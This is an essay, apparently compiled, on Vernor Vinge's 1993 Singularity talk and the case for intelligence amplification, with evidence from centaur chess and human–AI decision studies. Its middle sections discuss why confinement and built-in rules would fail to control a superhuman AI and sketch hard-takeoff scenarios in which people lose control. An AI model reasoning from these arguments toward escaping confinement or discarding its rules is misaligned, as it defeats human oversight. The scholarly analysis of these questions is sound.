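# Intelligence amplification as the safer path to the Singularity: Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument, his doubts and its readers

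## Vinge's 1993 talk and the idea of amplifying human intelligence

Intelligence amplification (IA) means raising human intellect with computers, networks, brain interfaces or biology, rather than building a separate artificial mind. The idea dates from the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, argued at a symposium in Ohio in March 1993 that superhuman intelligence might come from amplified people as well as from machines, and that its arrival would bring on what he called the Singularity. He had hoped that amplification would be the safer way to reach it, but he admitted in the same talk that he could not show this.

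Vinge (1944–2024) earned his doctorate in mathematics in 1971 and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time. His novella *True Names* (1981) was among the first stories with a worked-out cyberspace, a shared world inside computer networks, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* won a Hugo Award, science fiction's top prize, in the year of the talk. He had already written about the Singularity a decade earlier. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* begins with a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which he calls there "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an online debate among invited commentators, counts the 1993 text as his first article on the topic, which is correct if the magazine column is not considered an article.

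Vinge spoke at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and the Ohio Aerospace Institute and held on 30 and 31 March 1993. A volunteer group of Lewis scientists and engineers ran it to get colleagues talking about far-off technology. Schilling's *Announcement and CFP* (1992), posted to computer-graphics and robotics newsgroups, billed Vinge as a mathematician and science fiction writer. According to the organisers' foreword in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the meeting took place at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, and they chose keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. The other three keynote speakers were the roboticist Hans Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and the virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger. NASA's catalogue record for *Vision 21* gives the purpose as stimulating thought about the technologies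 that space exploration will need over the next thousand years. Vinge's abstract predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after.

### The versions of the text

NASA printed the talk in the proceedings with thirty annotated sources, and Vinge kept the same text on his university web page. Stewart Brand, guest editor of an issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, later asked Vinge for his current views on the Singularity. Vinge answered that he had just presented a paper on it, then revised the paper and sent it to him. Brand published the revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), in the winter 1993 issue, and remarked in his introduction that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction. The magazine text is a little tighter and omits, among other things, Vinge's guess that the Internet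 might bring humanity to the Singularity before anything else did.

Ten years later Vinge added comments to the essay, one of which is dated 2003. He may have written them for the same magazine: the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross (2002) reported on an email list that *Whole Earth* planned to devote its entire spring issue to the Singularity and had invited Vinge to contribute. The annotated essay reappeared in 2013 in Max More and Natasha Vita-More's collection *The Transhumanist Reader*. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013) credits the NASA talk but takes most of its wording from the magazine version, with the 2003 comments placed between the old paragraphs. Quotations from "the 1993 essay" may therefore come from any of three slightly different texts.

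### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Vinge used "Singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and earlier models of the future stop working. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) connects the two by arguing that greater intelligence speeds up progress, which can in turn produce still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale.

Vinge used evolution to convey the scale of the change. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which can test a variation only by letting it live or die. Humans can test a "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from present humans as humans are from the lower animals. For the weeks following the event, he had "only analogies to point to", and he chose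 the rise of humankind.

Vinge quoted two predecessors, neither of whom had quite the same idea. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, brought on by ever-accelerating technology. Vinge read this as a remark about ordinary progress. For him, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would only get more technical riches than it could properly absorb. The statistician I. J. Good came closer to Vinge's idea in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good pointed out that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

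Good's explosion starts with a machine. Vinge kept the explosion and widened the start, listing four ways in which science might bring it about:

1. Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. Interfaces between computers and people so intimate that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
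4. Biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

Only the first of the four routes leaves people out. Vinge saw the number of routes as another reason to expect the event, since one may succeed where another fails. That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the routes are not independent. He said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In 2003 he added that the fourth does too, indirectly, so a long stall in hardware would hold up all four.

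Vinge also based his dates on hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid setting another deadline that kept moving, Vinge named specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the steady improvement of computers with estimates of what a brain can do, which varied widely. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. If so, the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion, and the Singularity might never come.

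In 2003 Vinge still thought the range reasonable, but he wrote that he had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware and never learn to organise it. He expressed this as a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Every tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what the software can do, so exponential improvement in hardware would improve software only linearly, with no runaway growth. The thirty years given in the abstract ended in 2023, but the wider range he actually committed himself to runs until 2030.

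Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, asked the closing panel the older question of whether any mind could design one cleverer than itself. Vinge replied that the answer is no if "design" means understanding the product as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But people building the largest computer systems were already working more loosely. They let their tools generate partial solutions, used other tools and their own gut feeling to discard the poor ones, and did more of whatever worked. He added that parents do not understand the children they make either.

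### Amplification before 1993

Vinge called the approach that contrasts with AI "Intelligence Amplification" and gave networks and human–computer interfaces as examples. He argued that every improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, and that most of the developers responsible do not recognise their work as intelligence amplification. Even in 1993, he supposed, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

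That example shows how broad the term is. A researcher who does very well on a test with the help of a workstation is an amplified human, but nobody would call the result a Singularity. The third route requires users who are superhumanly intelligent. Vinge didn't specify when a helpful tool would make its user superhuman, so the beginning of the amplification route is less clear than the arrival of an "awake" computer.

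The phrase was already decades old. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection, or picking the right candidate from a set. Intelligence tests measure much the same ability. Since machinery can amplify the power to select, Ashby concluded that it should be able to amplify intellectual power just as it amplifies physical power. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist turned computer scientist, looked forward to brains and computers coupled so tightly that the partnership would think as no human brain ever had. Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed tools and working methods that would let people grasp complex situations faster and solve problems that had seemed insoluble. By the mid-1960s his laboratory at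 the Stanford Research Institute was using such a system for its own daily work. Engelbart also saw a feedback loop. People's tools for handling information limit how well they can develop new tools, so better tools help them build still better ones. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that people remain part of the process.

None of these three men appears among Vinge's thirty sources. Good does, but in 1993 Vinge quoted him only on the ultraintelligent machine. When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper for the annotations, he noted that Good had also speculated about a symbiosis of humans and machines as an interim step, and had proposed chess teams made up of a human and a computer. Vinge had presented such teams in his talk as his own idea.

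The precursors that Vinge did record were works of fiction. The earliest story he knew of about amplification through a link between brain and computer was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", published in *If* in March 1962. Vinge's own "Bookworm, Run!", his second published story, followed in *Analog* in March 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence by surgery and given a wireless link to a large database. He accidentally gains access to the United States government's main database, takes in all of it, realises that he has committed a serious federal crime, and flees. Vinge thought that the important sequel would be about the first amplified human. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected his attempt at such a story with the words "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In the 1993 talk, Vinge describes much the same problem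 for writers of hard science fiction in general, who run into "an opaque wall across the future".

Others at VISION-21 also discussed amplifying human intelligence. According to the notes of Vinge's workshop in the NASA proceedings, the sculptor Rob Fisher offered his own use of computer modelling as an example of what Vinge meant by the human/machine interface. On the panel, Landis suggested that computers might serve best as enhancers of intelligence, with machines doing what people do badly and people doing the rest. Krueger answered, "That may be an intermediate stage," and Moravec agreed. In a paper for the symposium, Moravec imagined a later stage in which people would wire their nerves to remote and simulated bodies, then replace their failing brains with electronics bit by bit until none of the original remained.

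### Kinds of superhuman mind and speeds of arrival

Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is of human quality but runs much faster. His example was a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people around it, which would fit nearly two years of thought into a minute of outside time and about nineteen thousand years into a week. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. A strongly superhuman mind differs in quality as well as speed. Because such a mind is hard for humans to describe, he asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running enormously faster than normal, and whether a thousand years of "doggy living" could ever produce one human insight.

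The expected answer is no, and if that is right, speed alone does not take a mind past the limits of its design. The NASA text adds in brackets that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" first and then run fast. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, but that the best guesses about life after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. Strongly superhuman entities, he thought, would probably communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. That places amplification closer to the strong kind than it first appears, since networks and interfaces change how minds connect but do little to make neurons fire faster.

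The 1993 talk was vague about how quickly all this would happen. Vinge wrote of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two. He was more specific in his 2003 annotations, where he defined a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control that takes just a few hundred hours, or a couple of weeks. His example was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983). A soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century, and for that he referred readers to Moravec's book *Robot* (1999). The terms describe only the pace of the change, so either speed could go with either kind of superhumanity. Vinge had no term for a transition of intermediate length, such as six months or five years.

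## How the talk arrives at amplification as a safer route

After describing the Singularity, Vinge asked whether people could avoid it. He considered bans, physical confinement and built-in rules, and rejected them all before turning to other paths to the Singularity, including amplification. Some of his reasons for rejecting these safeguards apply to amplified people as well as to machines, so they matter to the rest of the argument.

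### Why a ban would fail

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", work towards it would continue, because each advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic. Those who forbid an advance merely ensure that somebody else gets it first. The only such bans he mentioned were fictional, and he cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

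The closing panel, which NASA printed in the proceedings, contains a blunter version. Stoker asked whether anyone really wanted a world in which machines put people out of business. Krueger answered that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go", and broke off while raising the possibility of not getting there first.

This explains why a ban by one country would fail, but it explains less well why a ban by all governments would. If every government banned the work, no lawful rival could get ahead, so Vinge has to assume that somebody would cheat. In the notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) came closer to stating this assumption when he wrote that secret military research on amplification "can't be banned". Speaking to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the various paths, many of them unaware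 that they were part of the enterprise. Any ban would therefore be hard to draft, because the law would have to separate their work from ordinary improvements to networks, sensors and interfaces.

The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, started from the opposite position but ended up close to Vinge. He argued that humankind should not build strong AI until someone can show that it is reliably stable and obedient. But he conceded that the power it confers and the logic of arms races will be hard to resist, and that history gives little reason to count on restraint. A ban might still delay strong AI by some decades. Such a delay is compatible with everything Vinge wrote about competition, and it could matter a great deal to someone who wants one route to the Singularity to arrive before another.

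### Why confinement and rules would fail

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularised nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed safeguards short of a ban. He agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming and that they threatened the human status quo, but thought people could use them safely by confining them physically or binding them with rules, and by examining whatever they produced. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

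Drexler had a similar plan for confining microscopic machines, and for them it looks strong. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* says his book outlined a "sealed assembler lab" in which a researcher could build anything. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a spark of static electricity can incinerate the device. But the wall only has to stop objects. People would build a superhuman mind for its answers, so its confinement would have to let those answers out.

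Vinge objected to confinement because the machine would think much faster than the people confining it. He asked his listeners to imagine that they were confined to their homes with limited access to data, and that their masters thought a million times more slowly than they did. At that ratio, one hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the machine. If an examiner spent an eight-hour day on a single answer, the machine would have more than 900 years before the next exchange. Vinge concluded that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

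The figure of a million is only an illustration, and the builders could run their machine more slowly. This would give its keepers more time to think, but the machine would lose to a rival's faster one, so the objection again depends on competition. The thought experiment also depends on the prisoner wanting to leave. A person locked in a house would want to, but Vinge gave no separate reason to expect this of a machine.

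Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the mind itself. Vinge's example was Asimov's Laws, which forbid the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction to harm people and require them to obey. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted version, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous version. He was sorry to give the idea up. He imagined a willing slave, a thousand times as capable as its owner, that could grant every safe wish in a thousandth of its time, and he added that he might wish to become such a being himself.

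Vinge did not defend his assumption that making a machine safe must reduce its ability so much. Owners have good reason to prefer a machine that does as it is told, so obedience could be a selling point. Competition favours the unrestricted machine mainly where buyers underrate the danger or where the harm falls on other people. Both are likely enough in an arms race, where his argument is most convincing.

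### The choice of initial conditions

Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, the result could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. He expected that superhuman minds would still use minds of roughly human ability as components. Some might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. These minds might be the closest thing left to human beings. Against this he offered only a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered from Good: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it.

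Vinge argued that people could still influence what happens because "we are the initiators". Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, he said, and people are free to set initial conditions that lead to less hostile outcomes. He conceded that, as with avalanches, the right nudge may not be obvious. In the NASA text, the sentence containing this concession ends with a colon, and the next heading introduces Intelligence Amplification.

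In his 2003 annotations, Vinge added here that whether foresight makes any difference may depend on whether the takeoff is hard or soft. The most nightmarish hard takeoff he could think of came out of an arms race between two states, each with its own "manhattan project" for superhuman power. The last few hours of the race might contain the equivalent of decades of espionage and end with people surrendering all control to some very destructive goals. Two years later he compared the onset of a hard takeoff to that of an avalanche, an image he had used in 1993 to illustrate human influence, but now used to suggest that the takeoff might be beyond any rational planning.

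Vinge remained more hopeful about slow transitions. Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, recalls a March 2008 conversation in which Vinge thought people could play a significant role in shaping the outcome if the transition took years, and named amplification as one thing that might help them during that time.

### Three claims for amplification

Vinge made three separate claims for amplification, and the one he stated most firmly concerns ease rather than safety. He thought it "very likely" that amplification is a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the human brain already solves the hardest development problems. Building on the brain ought to be easier than first working out what people really are and then making machines that are all of it. The argument for safety depends on this claim too, because where competition defeats bans and rules, a dangerous route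 will get there first if the safe one takes longer.

Vinge answered Landis that people can build a mind they do not understand by keeping whatever works, which weakens the claim that amplification is easier. Moravec added on the same panel that roboticists were already working this way. In the 1970s they wrote their vision programs by hand and adjusted a few parameters at the end. By 1993 the best programs had several thousand parameters, which an outer program adjusted to maximize performance. If such a search can replace understanding, engineers can build intelligent machines without first finding out what people really are, and amplification loses much of its initial advantage. Building on the brain also requires connecting to it, and the richer connections on Vinge's list of projects were far beyond the techniques of the day.

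Vinge supported the claim about ease with "conjectural precedent" from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit one another, is the great driving force in evolution. In the magazine version a few months later, Vinge weakened this to "a great driving force".

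If Cairns-Smith and Margulis are right, a new kind of life can grow out of an older one or by joining with it. That gives some support to the idea that amplification is feasible, but much less to the idea that it is safe, because it leaves open how the older partner fares. In Cairns-Smith's theory the organic newcomers eventually took over from the crystals, and in Vinge's analogy people are the crystals. Margulis's best-known example is more encouraging. The mitochondria that supply animal and plant cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria and have lasted for more than a billion years inside their hosts. But they have also lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone, so it is hard to say whether the outcome was good for the bacteria.

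In 2010 Vinge made a more direct argument for safety, based on the interdependence of living things. Higher organisms cannot survive without much of the rest of life, and machines might also have deficiencies that only biological life can make up for. Even if machines had no such deficiencies, he thought, they should welcome ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup", since disasters can happen to any being. But this would give machines a reason to keep people around whether or not anyone chose amplification.

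Vinge mentions only once, in a parenthesis, that people would take part in what results: amplification "allows our participation in a kind of" transcendence. People who amplify themselves go along with the change, whereas those who build a separate mind may be left behind. He did not say whether taking part includes any control over the outcome.

Vinge made the remaining claim, about successors, only after reporting his disappointment with the safety of amplification. He supposed that people could "tailor the Singularity" and fulfill their most extravagant hopes. They would then ask, he thought, for humans to become "their own successors", and for knowledge of their roots to temper whatever injustice occurred. For people who stayed unaltered, the goal would be benign treatment, perhaps including the appearance of being the masters of godlike slaves. These are wishes, and they still take some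 injustice for granted and offer unaltered people only the appearance of control.

### How much Vinge asserted

Vinge wrote that he had hoped his discussion would yield "clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", but he was sure only that people should consider his proposals and that these might give them more options. Some of the proposals looked frightening to him, mainly because of how evolution has shaped the people who would use them.

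Vinge wanted people to recognise that research on networks and interfaces contained something "as profound" as AI, and potentially as wild. He said he was not proposing that AI research be "ignored or less funded"; the magazine version keeps "ignored" but drops the mention of funding. He also expected advances in AI to have applications in amplification "and vice versa". If so, money spent on amplification would also speed up AI, which makes it hard to turn his hope into a policy.

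The phrase "humans in the loop" is a later gloss and does not occur in the 1993 talk. Vinge came closest to it in the 2010 notes, where he wrote that computer networks, along with amplification, give hope that "something like humanity can provide guidance to further progress". He had come almost as close in 2005, when he suggested that amplification might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. He thought this might not slow the transition but could allow "some thoughtful consideration and control". Both statements are cautious. Guidance is less than control, and "something like humanity" could include beings who are no longer quite human.

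By 2010 Vinge was also less sure than his more enthusiastic readers that amplification was safe. He noted that many people regard it as a "safe and comforting path", reasoning that someone who keeps getting smarter might find the Singularity as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions. He did not think extreme amplification would be especially safe if it came abruptly, though he accepted that it could be gradual.

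The same notes contain the most concrete picture of how amplified people might stay in charge, which Vinge paraphrased from David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer. The computer portions of an amplified mind would form "a kind of neo-neocortex" and supply as much processing power as the mind needed. The organic portion would do the wanting and goal-setting that natural humans have always been good at. Brin's picture adds the computer as another layer to a common view of the present brain, in which the neocortex, the outer layer that does much of the reasoning, serves drives that come from older structures underneath.

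### The argument in numbered steps

Vinge never set the argument out formally. Assembled from the 1993 talk and his later notes, it runs as follows:

1. If people can create superhuman intelligence, competition will ensure that somebody does, whatever the law says.
2. Nobody can make a separately built superhuman mind safe by confining it or by building rules into it.
3. People can still influence the initial conditions, including how far amplification has progressed by the time superhuman intelligence arrives.
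4. Amplification is probably easier than AI, so it can arrive first or at least keep pace.
5. Amplified minds have a human origin, because people take part in the change and become their own successors.
6. Minds with a human origin stay under human control, or at least keep human motives, including some care for other people.
7. Therefore the Singularity is safer if it comes by way of amplification.

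Vinge himself argued for the first four steps, and the fifth nearly follows from the meaning of "amplification". He never asserted the sixth, which the conclusion requires. He presented it as something to wish for in 1993 and as a hope in the later talks.

In Brin's picture, the organic part of a mind directs the machine part of the same mind, so people without such a machine gain no control over anybody. Even within one mind the arrangement seems unstable, because the speed ratio Vinge used to argue against confinement applies here too. If the computer portions run a million times faster than the neurons, one second of hesitation in the organic part lasts more than eleven days for the rest of the mind. A mind that waits for its human part to choose the goals will lose to one that waits less often. Vinge himself described limits of this kind in 2010, writing that biological life "doesn't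 have legs" in this context, and that when people combine with networks, the human side stops at a few billion people while the machine side has far more room to grow.

Amplified people might lose control in this sense and still care about what humans care about. Moravec's VISION-21 workshop paper, "Pigs in Cyberspace", contains the best argument in the proceedings against counting on that. He imagined uploads, human minds copied into computers, which have to earn their memory and computing time in a market alongside artificial intelligences. An upload would be like a person in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, because it would have to turn every piece of data into a simulated object with a place, a colour or a face before it could think about it. To save the money this costs, the upload would drop its simulated body, then the parts of its mind that interpret the senses, and then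 begin to replace its innermost mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. Moravec wrote that the resulting mind could "in no sense be considered any longer human".

Nobody forces the upload to take any of these steps, and each one makes it more competitive. Moravec's story therefore depends on Vinge's first premise, that competition would strip safety rules out of machines because the rules make them less able. That premise rules out the other safeguards, but it also undermines the step that is supposed to make amplification safe. Human motives face the same pressure wherever they make an amplified person less able, and Vinge does not explain in the talk why they would survive it.

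According to the discussion notes, several people at Moravec's workshop questioned his assumption that such minds would go on competing, and asked whether survival instincts would persist in practically immortal beings. On the panel, Krueger doubted that computers would compete at all unless people programmed them to. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably be those whose creators had a motive to make them competitive. If so, a machine can acquire human competitiveness from its makers without being descended from humans, and human origin separates the two routes less sharply than the argument requires.

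Human origin may also bring motives that a machine could do without. The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* contrasts evolution, which favours whatever keeps an organism alive long enough to reproduce, with machine learning, which favours whatever performs well on a task. On that account, self-preservation underlies everything an animal can do, but an artificial system need not have it. An amplified person would have it from the start. The sixth step is therefore partly right, because amplified people would inherit human motives, but the argument also needs the kind motives to prevail over the rest.

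The step is easier to defend if amplification is slow. In 2010 Vinge described people and their near-term enhancements as "a form of first-mover", able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. People in the early stages of amplification would still be recognisably human and could refuse changes that threatened what they cared about. But refusing would put them at a disadvantage against those who accepted, unless selection worked on something larger than the individual mind. Vinge thought the most important issue for long-term optimism might be to find out, or create an answer to, what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era. He had touched on the possibility of a larger unit at the 1993 panel, where he said that bacteria exchange genetic material and so have more in common with one another than animals do. If amplified minds shared their discoveries in a similar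 way, a slower and more human member of the group could benefit from what the faster ones learned, and would have less reason to give up its human parts to keep up.

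## The amplification projects Vinge proposed and how they turned out

The safety argument holds only if the human part of an amplified mind keeps contributing something the machine part lacks. Otherwise, competition favours whoever leaves the human out. More than thirty years later, several of the projects Vinge proposed have results that can be used to test this condition.

Vinge listed eleven projects in 1993. Seven were for ordinary computer science departments: human/computer teams for problems usually left to machines, human/computer art, human/computer chess teams, interfaces that people could use away from a desk, decision support in which the user also guides the program, software for small networked groups, and the Internet as a combined human/machine tool. The other four would connect computers to living tissue: artificial limbs wired to nerves, slow links into the brain, a fast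 link through the optic nerve, and experiments on animal embryos. Work on chess teams, decision support, brain links and networked groups has produced the most useful measurements.

### Chess teams

Chess suits the test well because every game has a clear result, and the same rating scale covers people, programs and teams. In 1993 programs could already beat almost everyone, and Vinge asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better". He hoped that admitting human/computer teams to tournaments would stimulate research on amplification, as admitting computers had stimulated research on AI. His novel *The Peace War* (1984) had already included computer-assisted tournament chess.

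Garry Kasparov, then world champion, tried the idea in June 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He called it Advanced Chess, and in *The Chess Master and the Computer* he described the aim as the highest level of chess ever played, combining the best of human and machine. He played six games in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer and an hour per game. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, so equal computer help seems to have removed much of the gap between them.

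Kasparov won the tie-break, a five-minute game that left no time to consult a computer. Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, thought it the only decent game of the match and called the rest "utterly futile". *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists further matches of this kind in León until 2002. Both players in these matches were grandmasters using computers, so the results could not show whether a person added anything to what the computer could do alone.

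From 2005 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored a series of freestyle chess tournaments on the Internet, in which entrants could use any help they liked or let a program play unaided. The human/computer teams became known as centaurs. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first event. Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, about a thousand points below some of their opponents, on a scale where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they ran four chess programs on three computers and beat a team led by the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5 in the final. Two versions of Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware and up to 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of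 Freestyle tournament* (2005).

Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process had beaten both strong computers alone and strong players with a worse process. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reprints the passage, in which he credits the winners' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. The result supports Vinge's argument less than it seems to, because Cramton and Stephen knew far less about chess than the grandmasters they beat and contributed their knowledge of how to run the programs. One short final is also weak evidence, and an entrant from the United Arab Emirates who used Hydra won the second tournament ten months later.

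The computer scientist Kenneth Regan made a much larger comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves in all eight PAL tournaments, which ran from 2005 to 2008. He then compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by unaided programs from the same years. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best. For average size of error, they fell slightly short of parity. The unaided programs that did best on errors came from test matches with slower time limits, so the extra time may explain part of their success. Human partners probably added some strength in those years.

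By 2014 the advantage was much harder to see. Thirty entrants played one another that spring in the Freestyle Battle, for prizes totalling $20,000. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, the tournament director, Nickel (2014), counted 96 games between centaurs and unaided programs in the first 18 of 29 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. That is a lead of about 40 rating points, but the centaurs had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. With the colours evenly divided, their lead would be about 30 points, which could be chance over so few games. The centaurs had no lead against a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on powerful hardware, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

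Nickel also described what the people did. They managed the clock, compared programs that gave different results, chose between moves that the programs rated equally, and sent the analysis deeper into critical lines. They also used up time, made operating mistakes and interrupted calculations that an unaided program would have finished. In one game Erdogan Günes, playing Black, missed a winning queen check because his programs rated it as no better than a draw. The check worked only because of a later rook sacrifice, whose benefit appeared only about ten moves after that. Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check on its own. After someone entered the check and the next few moves, it found the sacrifice in about half a minute. A good human hunch about where to look could therefore save a few minutes of computing, though faster hardware reduces that saving.

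An unaided engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with another $20,000 in prizes, in 2017, and the best centaur came third. Ozymandias, one of the players, calculated performance ratings after twenty rounds, adjusting for blunders and lost connections (Ozymandias and Steamhammer, forum discussion, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*). Zor had 2600 and the best centaur who played all twenty rounds had 2589, a gap far too small to mean anything. Both had drawn at least 85% of their games.

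In *$20,000 ICUC*, Thomas A. Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias discussed the results with other participants. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained a library of opening moves for engines, said that for about eighteen months he had been unable to find a position that further calculation would not solve, apart from blocked positions and some endgames. Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played better than an engine, but by a "negligible" margin. Jef Kaan was more confident, saying he had done better as a centaur because, when he sensed an attack coming, he could pick an aggressive move from several that the engines rated highly. Ozymandias replied that Kaan's wins owed a good deal to poor moves in his opponents' prepared openings.

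The engines had improved, but there was also little room left for better play in chess. With correct play the game is almost certainly a draw, and once an engine rarely makes a losing mistake, neither a person nor a better machine can add much to its score. The players in 2017 proposed prescribed openings to bring back decisive games. When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper, he found that Good had already suggested shuffling the starting positions. Correspondence chess has the same problem, even though its players can spend days with their computers on a single move. In the world championship that Jon Edwards won in 2022, hardly any game was decided by one player outplaying the other, and Edwards won one of his games because his opponent gave away a knight.

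The ceiling makes chess a poor guide to work that can keep improving without limit. But an engine that reaches the ceiling alone doesn't need a human partner. Human help could still make a difference at the top for about twenty years, between Deep Blue's victory and Zor's.

### Decision support that listens

Vinge complained that decision support systems were too "oracular". They gave the user information, and he wanted the user to give the program guidance as well. Much of the later research nevertheless tested systems of this kind. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combines this research. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes, each expressed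 as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), so AI amplified them in Vinge's sense. But the combinations did worse than whichever partner, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

For Vinge's argument, the average matters less than whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. The likely reason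 is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. If so, as AI improves, there will be more tasks on which adding people makes the results worse.

The meta-analysis does not settle whether Vinge's design would do better. In more than 95% of cases, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is close to the arrangement he wanted to replace. Only three experiments divided the task in advance between the person and the machine. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain (g = 0.19), but they accounted for only about a tenth of the effect sizes, and the gain could be due to chance. Most of the experiments also predate the chatbots that people can now question and correct.

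Two medical trials suggest how much difference those make. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave fifty physicians difficult cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about sixteen points more than the conventional group. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues tested a more symmetrical arrangement with seventy clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either joint arrangement.

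A two-way exchange between physician and machine seems to have produced most of the gain that physicians in the earlier trial missed. The pair still did no better than the machine alone, and the machine wrote the synthesis. Both trials used written cases, so neither tested examining a patient or deciding what to ask, which a doctor on a ward also has to do.

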